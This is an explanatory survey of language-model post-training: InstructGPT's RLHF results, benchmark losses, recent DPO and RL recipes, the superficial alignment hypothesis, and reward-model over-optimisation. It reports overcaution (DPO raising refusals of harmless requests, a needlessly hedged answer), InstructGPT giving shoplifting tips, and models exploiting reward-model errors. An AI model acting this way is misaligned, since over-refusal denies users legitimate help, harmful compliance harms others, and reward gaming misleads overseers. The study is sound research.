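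InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the supervised model is the experiment's best measure of the preference stage, because the two models share a base model and a team of contractors. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the training prompts also differed. Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts for supervised training, while all the prompts for reinforcement learning came from customers, so InstructGPT had much more practice on the kind of request in the test. To rule out the effect of this extra practice, the researchers would have had to pay contractors to write answers to the reinforcement learning prompts too.

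InstructGPT attempted the right task and followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3 did. About a quarter of the prompts in the reward model's data contained such constraints. InstructGPT still had trouble with requests that combined several constraints, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

Preference training took much more computation than supervised fine-tuning but much less than training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took 60, and GPT-3's original training took 3,640. A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation a computer does in one day at 10^15 operations per second.

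### Possible advantages for InstructGPT

Customers had written the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which put plain GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. These prompts usually give the start of a text for the model to continue, such as "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3.", and some contain worked examples of the customer's task. This comparison is closer to real few-shot prompting than the one with the general prefix. The results did not change significantly, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before.

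Another objection is that the judges had also produced the training data, so InstructGPT might only have learned their personal tastes. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had contributed nothing to training and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so InstructGPT had not just learned the first group's tastes. But both groups came from the same two staffing companies, so the result can't show that people in general would agree.

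None of the judges were the customers who had sent the requests, and the judges marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts. Ouyang and colleagues did not run a test with the users.

### Invented facts, toxicity and bias

On tasks where answers should use only information in the prompt, such as summarisation, InstructGPT made something up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. Human raters found that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. An automatic scorer showed a much larger gain, from 25% to 69%, but two of TruthfulQA's creators pointed out that the scorer overstated the improvement. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

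InstructGPT could also be too cautious. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it said the result was impossible to predict accurately, then listed some likely outcomes. The researchers suspect this happened because they told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

How toxic InstructGPT was compared with GPT-3 depended on the instruction. When asked to continue a text respectfully, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two were about equally toxic. When asked to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic, with an average score of 0.40 from an automatic classifier, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. InstructGPT also gave tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store, while GPT-3 continued with similar questions. A model that follows instructions better will also follow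 harmful ones better unless its training discourages this.

Preference training did not reduce bias. One test compares the probabilities a model gives two sentences that differ in a single word, such as "he" or "she" for a mechanic. The score is the entropy of the two probabilities, which is 1 bit if the model has no preference and 0 if it is certain. GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. When instructed to be respectful and unbiased, GPT-3 averaged 0.796 and InstructGPT 0.696. InstructGPT became more certain of its choices, though not always in the direction of a stereotype.

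### Losses on public benchmarks

Training on customers' requests made GPT-3 worse on some standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax" and worry that it gives developers a reason to use models without such training. To reduce these losses, they mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into InstructGPT's training. The table shows scores for the models with 175 billion weights, with no worked examples in the prompt.

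| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | Preference training without original text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions on a text) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| QuAC (conversation about a text) | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a paragraph's ending) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
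| RTE (entailment) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

Preference training alone lowered scores by 21 points on SQuAD and 15 on translation. Mixing pretraining text into the training recovered most of this loss, and on HellaSwag it raised InstructGPT's score above GPT-3's. It helped little on DROP, where most of the loss had already occurred in the supervised model, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause.

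With several worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 33.3 on DROP, close to GPT-3's 35.3, and the two were level on SQuAD. Both tests score an answer by how many words it shares with a short reference answer. InstructGPT may therefore have become worse mainly at giving answers in the expected form, rather than at finding them, though the researchers did not test this.

A stronger KL penalty was not a good substitute for adding the original text. In the 1.3-billion-weight model, the losses on SQuAD and DROP remained even with a penalty 100 times as strong as usual, and the reward fell significantly. But adding the original text doubled the training time and did not prevent the losses permanently. When the researchers trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on both tests started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

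### Public models without reinforcement learning

The InstructGPT models available to customers differed from those in the experiment. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, they were trained with a "similar but slightly different" method. Many people overlooked this and assumed that the public models had been trained with RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher who had made this mistake, corrects it for two of the models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002.

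According to a commenter on the post, OpenAI later said that it had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on answers written by people and on model answers that contractors had rated 7 out of 7. This is supervised training, without the reward model and PPO used for the next model, text-davinci-003.

Results for "InstructGPT" from 2022 are therefore not always evidence about reinforcement learning. For example, Wei and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 could follow reversed labels, but that model was not itself trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could still have influenced it indirectly. According to another comment, Jan Leike said that the top-rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, and he did not specify how OpenAI had trained those.

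### What each stage adds in recent recipes

Supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning were the standard steps when ChatGPT came out, according to Lambert, and developers have since added more stages and data. They disagree about how much each stage should do. Chang and colleagues conclude from their work at Amazon that supervised fine-tuning builds most of a model's abilities and that later stages refine them. The developers of Mellum 2 left out preference training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check the answer to every prompt in their reinforcement learning data, so they didn't need a reward model, whose errors might have dominated the training. Developers can't do the same for tasks such as writing a short story, because a program can't check the answer.

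How much preference training improves a model depends heavily on the comparisons used. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applies DPO with different datasets to the same supervised model, a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights. The supervised model scored 38.1% on the science questions of ARC Challenge. After DPO with five existing datasets, scores ranged from 38.4% to 43.6%, and the researchers' best mixture reached 44.3%. On GPQA, a harder science test, the supervised model scored 26.1%, and three of the five existing datasets lowered the score.

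*Olmo 3* tests preference training (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, separately and together, on the 7-billion-weight version that reasons before answering. The supervised model averaged 70.1 on ten tests. DPO raised this to 72.7, reinforcement learning to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. Each stage therefore added to the gain from the other, though each result comes from a single evaluation run.

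The gains look very different from one kind of test to another. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report their model's scores after each training stage. The table compares the 70-billion-weight version with Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, which went through DPO before reinforcement learning rather than after. AlpacaEval measures the win rate on open-ended requests, as judged by a language model. The two teams ran their tests differently, so only changes within each model are meaningful.

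| Test | Olmo: supervised | Olmo: then DPO | Olmo: then RL | Apertus: supervised | Apertus: then RL | Apertus: then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 22.6 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| IFEval (checkable constraints) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 38.0 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 75.1 | 72.0 | 77.2 |
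| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 | 72.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |

In both models, preference training made by far the largest difference on open-ended requests, adding 28 points for Olmo and 34 for Apertus. It slightly lowered scores on checkable constraints, which reinforcement learning raised. Reinforcement learning after DPO also reversed 10 points of Olmo's gain on AlpacaEval. The order of the stages therefore affects the balance between performance on judged responses and on checkable constraints.

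Some of Apertus's gain may come from longer answers. Reinforcement learning had shortened its answers from an average of 367 tokens to 253, and the first round of DPO then lengthened them to 495. But the finished model scored 67.2% on AlpacaEval in a separate evaluation that corrects for length, so length is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

DPO also raised both models' scores in mathematics, by 12 points for Olmo and 7 for Apertus, whereas InstructGPT mostly lost points on academic tests. But InstructGPT learned from people's rankings, while many of Olmo's preferred answers came from a stronger model, so Olmo's preference stage could also pass on some of that model's abilities. The gains in mathematics are therefore weak evidence about what human preferences would add.

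Xu and colleagues also kept six tests out of development, including the choice between versions. On these, the 70-billion-weight model averaged 53.2 after supervised fine-tuning, 55.7 after reinforcement learning and 56.4 after DPO. DPO added only 0.7 points, compared with 5.9 on the 37 tests that had guided development. This is partly because the six tests cover knowledge, reasoning and mathematics but not open-ended requests, where DPO helped most. DPO also made the model much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, a drawback these averages do not reflect.

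## How much instruction following the base model already has

Current recipes add several stages of training to a base model. Researchers have also tried to find out how little a base model needs to follow instructions, in some cases without changing its weights.

### An assistant prompt and context distillation

In 2021, Askell and colleagues turned Anthropic's base models into assistants with a prompt of about 4,600 words. It contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The user's request came after the last conversation, so the most plausible continuation was what that assistant would say next. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without much planning, before they had any tests to optimise the prompt for.

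None of the conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. Without the prompt, larger models produced more toxic text than smaller ones. The prompt reduced toxicity, and when the text to be continued was already toxic, it helped larger models most. On two programming tests, the prompt lowered the smaller models' scores, apparently by confusing them, but raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion weights. A shorter prompt with only one conversation seemed to give worse results when contractors compared the models' answers.

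Askell and colleagues still expected prompting to have significant limits. A prompted model may only imitate some blend of its training text, which would stop it from doing better than that text. It may also only imitate honesty. For example, it might imply that it can book a flight, presumably because a human assistant could.

The prompt also took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens that the models could process at once, in every conversation. Fine-tuning a model on the 14 conversations would save this space, but it has a different effect from prompting. If a prompt contains the list 1, 2, … 63, a model predicts with near certainty that 64 comes next. A model fine-tuned on the same list doesn't predict that a new text will begin with 64, although it quickly picks up the counting pattern once a list has started.

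Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model without the prompt to match its own predictions with the prompt. The loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions:

L(θ) = D_KL(p_0(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

C is the prompt, and X is text from a large corpus, such as the original training data. p_0 is the original model, and p_θ is the model being trained. Suppose p_0 gives a token a probability of 0.3 with the prompt and 0.01 without it. Training then moves p_θ's probability for that token from 0.01 towards 0.3, even though p_θ never receives the prompt.

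The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many tests, including tests of toxicity. Contractors preferred the prompted model's answers about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation slightly reduces quality.

### A thousand demonstrations

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing, and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The requests varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

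Crowdworkers then compared the model, also called LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They rated its answer as equal to or better than that of text-davinci-003 65% of the time, Google's Bard 58%, Anthropic's Claude 46% and GPT-4 43%. These figures include ties, so people preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts themselves. A separate group of them wrote the training prompts, but the two groups had been in close contact, which may have made the test easier.

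Zhou and colleagues argue from these results that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities before alignment, by which they mean instruction tuning and preference training, and that alignment only teaches it which formats to use with users. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is true, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

In smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the quality and variety of the data mattered more than the amount. ChatGPT graded answers from 1 to 6, and a model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored about half a point higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Adding more examples of the same kind brought much smaller gains.

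The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers and rated half of them excellent. Only six failed to meet the request. On 20 requests unlike anything in the training data, four answers failed. LIMA was weaker on safety, giving safe responses to only 6 of 10 malicious test prompts. Only 13 of its training prompts were harmful or toxic.

LIMA could hold a coherent conversation although its training data contained only single exchanges. Adding 30 written dialogues made its conversations much better. This fits the hypothesis well, because 30 dialogues are far too few to teach a model conversation from scratch.

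### Three worked examples instead of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, studied how alignment changes individual tokens. They had the chat-tuned version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 requests, always choosing the most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

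The two models had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions, and the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The tokens that the base model ranked lower mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "cannot". Words that carried facts, such as the name of a dog breed, were usually already the base model's first choice. The models differed most near the start of an answer.

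However, the base model in this test always continued an answer the tuned model had begun. An answer is much more likely to follow "Thank you for asking! The" than to follow the bare question. The test therefore shows that the two models' predictions agree once an answer is under way. Counting positions also gives every token the same weight, even though a single "cannot" near the start can turn help into a refusal.

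The result suggested that a good prompt might replace training. Lin and colleagues wrote one called URIAL, which uses the same general rules for the assistant and three worked examples for every request. The example answers acknowledge the question, list points in detail, and end with a friendly summary. On the researchers' own set of 1,000 requests, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B with URIAL matched or outperformed the developers' tuned versions.

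### URIAL with stronger models and follow-up requests

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with more base models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores a model's answer to a request and then its answer to a follow-up, on a scale of 1 to 10. The table compares base models prompted with URIAL to the versions their developers tuned.

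| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned | Average, URIAL | Average, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 | 4.83 | 6.53 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 | 6.27 | 7.64 |
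| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

URIAL nearly matched tuning on Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used, but did much worse than tuning on newer models. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the score on first answers hardly changed with URIAL but rose by 1.6 points with tuning. Part of that rise may come from a better base model that responds better to training, rather than from improved post-training.

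For Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, roughly three quarters or more of the gap comes from the follow-up requests. Zhao and colleagues suspected this was because URIAL's examples contain only single exchanges. Adding more single exchanges to the prompt raised the score for first answers but lowered it for follow-ups.

Adding follow-up questions and answers to the three examples raised the follow-up score of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more examples with two exchanges each raised it to 6.71. The tuned version scored 7.73, so the lack of follow-ups in the original examples explains a large part of the gap but not all of it.

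### Decoding settings

Some of URIAL's success came from how the software picked tokens. One setting, the temperature T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token. Another setting, the repetition penalty, makes tokens less likely if they have already occurred.

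Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and a repetition penalty of 1.15, which are not the standard settings for MT-Bench. With these settings, the base Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers when given no worked examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score depended strongly on the temperature, while the tuned version did about equally well with every setting.

Random sampling is risky for a base model because a single bad token can lead the text away from the answer, and a long answer gives many chances to pick one. Always taking the most probable token avoids this. Fine-tuning apparently makes bad continuations much less likely, so even random sampling gives good answers.

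### More examples in the prompt

Adding worked examples from SkillMix, a carefully written dataset, improved on URIAL. Scores stopped rising after 10 to 30 examples, whereas hundreds can help with tasks such as translation and classification. Choosing a few examples well worked better than adding many at random. With three more examples chosen by a search, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 on first answers in MT-Bench, compared with 8.27 for its tuned version. The search picked the examples that gave the best MT-Bench scores, so the gain may be smaller on other requests.

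To compare prompting and training more fairly, Zhao and colleagues also used the same data for both, with between 3 and 4,000 examples. With a small set of high-quality examples, the two methods scored almost the same on first answers. Fine-tuning did clearly better on follow-ups, where the prompted model did even worse than the base model without examples. They suggest the prompted model follows the style of its examples too closely.

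### Why mismatched answers hurt

Min and colleagues found that random labels in the prompt hardly lowered classification accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this also holds for open-ended requests by mixing up the questions and answers in the worked examples. The table shows scores for first answers with URIAL's three examples and with six examples.

| Content of the worked examples | Mistral-7B v0.2, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral-7B v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
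|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |

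Examples with mismatched answers usually made the models perform worse than they did with no examples, and answers from other categories, such as code in reply to a request for a story, generally hurt performance most. This fits the view that worked examples are evidence about the task. Examples with random labels still show that the task is classification, but when a prompt pairs questions with unrelated answers, the most likely continuation is another unrelated answer, and each additional mismatched pair makes that more likely.

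With three examples, the answers alone worked almost as well as complete question-answer pairs. The base model apparently didn't need examples of how answers relate to questions, as long as the prompt didn't contradict the usual relation.

### Training on answers alone

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found something similar for training. They fine-tuned two base models on LIMA's answers without the instructions, and compared each with the same model trained on the instruction-answer pairs. A judging model scored the models' answers, with a correction for length.

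| Training | Llama-2-7B, win rate against instruction tuning | OLMo-7B, win rate against instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality, so training on answers alone came close to full instruction tuning. Some answers start by repeating the request, which would reveal the link between them, but this probably explains little of the result. Fewer than 10% of LIMA's answers do this, and rewriting the data to remove most of the repetition left OLMo-7B's win rate almost unchanged.

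Hewitt and colleagues suggest that base models already link instructions to suitable answers. They tested this by measuring how often a model gives a higher probability to the right answer to an instruction than to the answer to a different instruction. The base version of Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the tuned version 77.4%. Answers often share words with their instructions, so this test may not require much understanding of the request.

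A base model can rank answers correctly and still not write them, if other kinds of text are more probable. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, the model gives a probability of 0.001 to a suitable recipe, 0.00001 to an answer to some other question, and 0.05 to another request. If training makes every kind of answer 1,000 times as likely relative to other text, the three probabilities will be in the ratio 1 to 0.01 to 0.05, and the model will write the recipe far more often than either of the other two.

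This explanation doesn't cover the rest of the table, because a poem is a bad answer to most requests. Models trained only on poems still wrote recipes and biographies when asked, and wrote verse only for requests similar to their training data. Of the five narrow datasets, only chess gave little or no improvement.

Hewitt and colleagues also got Llama-2-7B to follow instructions with three handwritten rules and no training. The rules slowly raise the probability of ending the answer, penalise repeated tokens, and change the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. Their method multiplies the base model's probabilities by those from the rules. This raised the win rate against a small model tuned on about 1,000 examples from 2.4% to 24.4%. The result is surprising, but a small model tuned on so few examples is a modest standard, and it still won about three-quarters of the comparisons.

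Some of these results may depend on whether the original training text included instructions with answers. Developers increasingly include them, and nobody outside Meta can rule this out for Llama 2. OLMo-7B's developers had not deliberately included any, and its results were similar.

### Small models and other languages

Prompting would be most useful for languages with few instruction datasets, because plain text is much easier to collect. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) tested URIAL in several languages and on small models. A version of GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness and factual accuracy. Each row of the table averages a Llama model and a model from EuroLLM, a family built for European languages.

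| Models and languages | Instruction only | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 billion weights, English | 3.62 | 4.06 | 4.45 |
| 8 and 9 billion weights, English, Spanish and French | 3.30 | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| 1 and 1.7 billion weights, English | 1.83 | 2.83 | 3.74 |

Model size affected the gap between URIAL and tuning much more than language did. The gap grew from 0.39 to 0.91 points in the small models, but only to 0.47 with the other two languages included. Most of the gap in small models comes from Llama, whose 1-billion-weight version scored 2.70 with URIAL and 4.20 after tuning. The small EuroLLM model scored 2.96 with URIAL and 3.28 after tuning. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest that preference training may explain the difference between the two, since the tuned Llama models had it and the EuroLLM models did not.

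With URIAL, base models replied in the right language almost as consistently as the tuned versions, but they were less reliably safe. In English, the larger models were about equally safe with URIAL and with tuning. In Spanish, Llama's safety score with URIAL fell by 1.24 points. Tuning didn't guarantee safety either. The tuned version of the smallest EuroLLM scored only 1.63 for safety, while its base model with URIAL scored 3.23.

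### Skills that keep improving with more data

All these tests measure how good an answer to a general request looks to a judge. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that this favours the hypothesis, because style is easy to learn from a few examples. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that need several facts. The scores roughly followed a power law:

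P ∝ D^(1/b)

P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. The law can't hold indefinitely, since no score can exceed 100%, but within this range the score kept rising with more examples.

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the mistakes of Llama-3 models to separate style from skill. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept decreasing as the researchers added more examples.

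They also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the problems in the GSM8K test, and the maths copy solved 46.5%. GPT-4o then compared the two copies' responses to these problems, using the instructions from the LIMA paper. It preferred the LIMA copy's responses 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time. Win rates can therefore be badly misleading about skills like mathematics. On questions that need several facts, however, GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model.

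This is strong evidence against using 1,000 general demonstrations for every purpose, but weaker evidence that training taught the model mathematics it could not do before. The maths examples also showed the model how to break a problem into steps, which may have brought out an ability it already had. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that models may learn to apply their reasoning effectively.

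Another experiment used 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's original training ended. Each prompt contained a description of an event and a question that needed one more step, such as who a certain singer's father is. The base model answered 34% correctly, while a version already trained to answer other questions step by step answered 71% correctly. This training therefore also helped the model use facts it had not learned before.

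### The shortest program that adapts a model

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as knowledge, an ability or a format. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to avoid these words by measuring the length of a program. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

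T is the task, δ is the required score and θ is the model's weights. P_θ is a program that can use those weights, which don't count towards its length. The formula gives the length of the shortest program that reaches the required score.

The restated hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. For example, a program that solves 90% of school maths problems without a model would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle English, planning and arithmetic. With a good model, a few lines of code and a suitable prompt might be enough.

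This puts different methods on the same scale. A program can contain worked examples for the prompt, examples for fine-tuning the model before it answers, or a small set of additional weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress the text with the model itself, so that a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.01 takes 6.6 bits. Text to which the model assigns high probability therefore adds very little to a program's length.

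Without adaptation, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of about 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised the score of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Longer programs brought no substantial improvement. The shortest useful programs were prompts, medium-length ones contained training examples, and the longest added weights.

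Instruction following took more information. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable constraints, the models reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 1.25 megabytes. This is still tiny compared with the terabytes of text the models were originally trained on.

The researchers also compared models before and after post-training. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model needed a program of about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 1 kilobyte hardly helped. On this view, post-training stores in the weights the information that a user would otherwise have to supply. This drop in program length may be partly because the post-training data included training examples for both GSM8K and IFEval.

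Post-training also raised the best scores. On IFEval, the best score for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. Post-training may have added new abilities, or a short program that nobody found might have reached 70.5% with the base model. The method can't distinguish between these explanations, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in general and the lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report are only upper limits.

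They reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that the required score is part of the definition, so a short program can get a model to a good score even if the last few points take far more information. This is fair, but it means giving up the claim that a few examples are enough to reach a model's best performance. The restatement also sets no limit on how long a program can be before the adaptation stops being superficial.

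### The growing amount of post-training

Lambert agrees that the base model determines most of the final model's potential. He compares it to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, which a team keeps for the season while it improves everything around it. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average test score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed only the post-training.

He nevertheless calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. A base model trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning can learn to write out long chains of reasoning and do better on many other reasoning tests. He doesn't consider such a change superficial. A few thousand demonstrations can improve scores on chat tests, but these gains don't always carry over to harder tasks.

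Lambert also points to the growing amount of compute used for post-training. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for its base model. By 2026, a single reinforcement learning experiment could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. He expects that light post-training will still only bring out abilities the base model already has, but that this won't remain true of post-training for the most advanced models.

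These resource requirements don't contradict the restated hypothesis, which is about the length of the final program and not the work of finding it. Reinforcement learning could use a huge amount of computation to find a change that is short to describe. But the requirements are evidence against the practical conclusion that developers need only a small set of good examples.

### Using what the model represents

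Post-training can also change whether a model's answers use information it already has. *Represented but misread*, from November 2026, tests this on six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether a person or an AI model wrote a German text. The study compares the models' answers with those of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity.

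It scores both with d′, a standard measure of how well a judge tells two groups apart. A d′ of 0 is chance. At 1, the judge ranks a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text 76% of the time. A negative value means the judge tends to rank them the wrong way round. For short chat messages, the probes had a median d′ of 1.35, so the information was present in the models, but the models' answers were often close to chance or below it.

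Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average. A drop of that size would take a model from chance to ranking the AI text as more AI-like only about 40% of the time. The decline varied with the model and the wording of the prompt. In the models with published checkpoints for each stage, it mostly occurred during supervised fine-tuning. Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt often helped, but the post-trained models still did worse than their base models in all five comparisons.

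With negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training had the opposite effect. Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several models didn't use this information in their answers until they were post-trained.

These results mostly fit the idea that post-training leaves a model's knowledge in place. They fit less well with the idea that post-training changes only style, since it made some judgments much better and others worse. In the two models the study examined most closely on the authorship task, much of the change came from weights in the early layers, so the changes were not confined to the last layers, where a model produces its answer.

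A small amount of data could determine whether fine-tuning made the model's judgments better or worse. The study fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether a human or an AI had written a news text. The added judgments made the model better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries. But they made it rank human and AI chat messages the wrong way round, because some features typical of AI writing in news are more typical of human writing in chats.

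## Where preference training fails, and training on checkable constraints

A reward model only approximates people's judgements, so its scores can keep rising during training after the answers have stopped improving. Two of its best-studied errors are favouring long answers and favouring answers that agree with the user. Developers now also train models on requirements that a program can check, which avoids the reward model's errors but introduces others.

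### When higher scores stop meaning better answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can safely be optimised for high reward-model scores. They used InstructGPT's reward model as a "gold" judge because asking people to judge answers throughout many training runs would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. When they optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell, which they call over-optimisation.

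They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far the optimisation had gone, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. These formulas fit the gold score R well:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

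Here α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel that gain. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when choosing among about 1,400 answers and fall to 1.16 when choosing among 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

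Random noise explains only part of the problem. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both vary by the same amount. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, because half of its lead is noise. But a higher score would still mean a better answer on average, so this kind of noise can't make the gold score fall. One possible cause of the fall is that the reward model consistently overrates certain kinds of answer, and training pushes the language model toward them.

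Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than guessing. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

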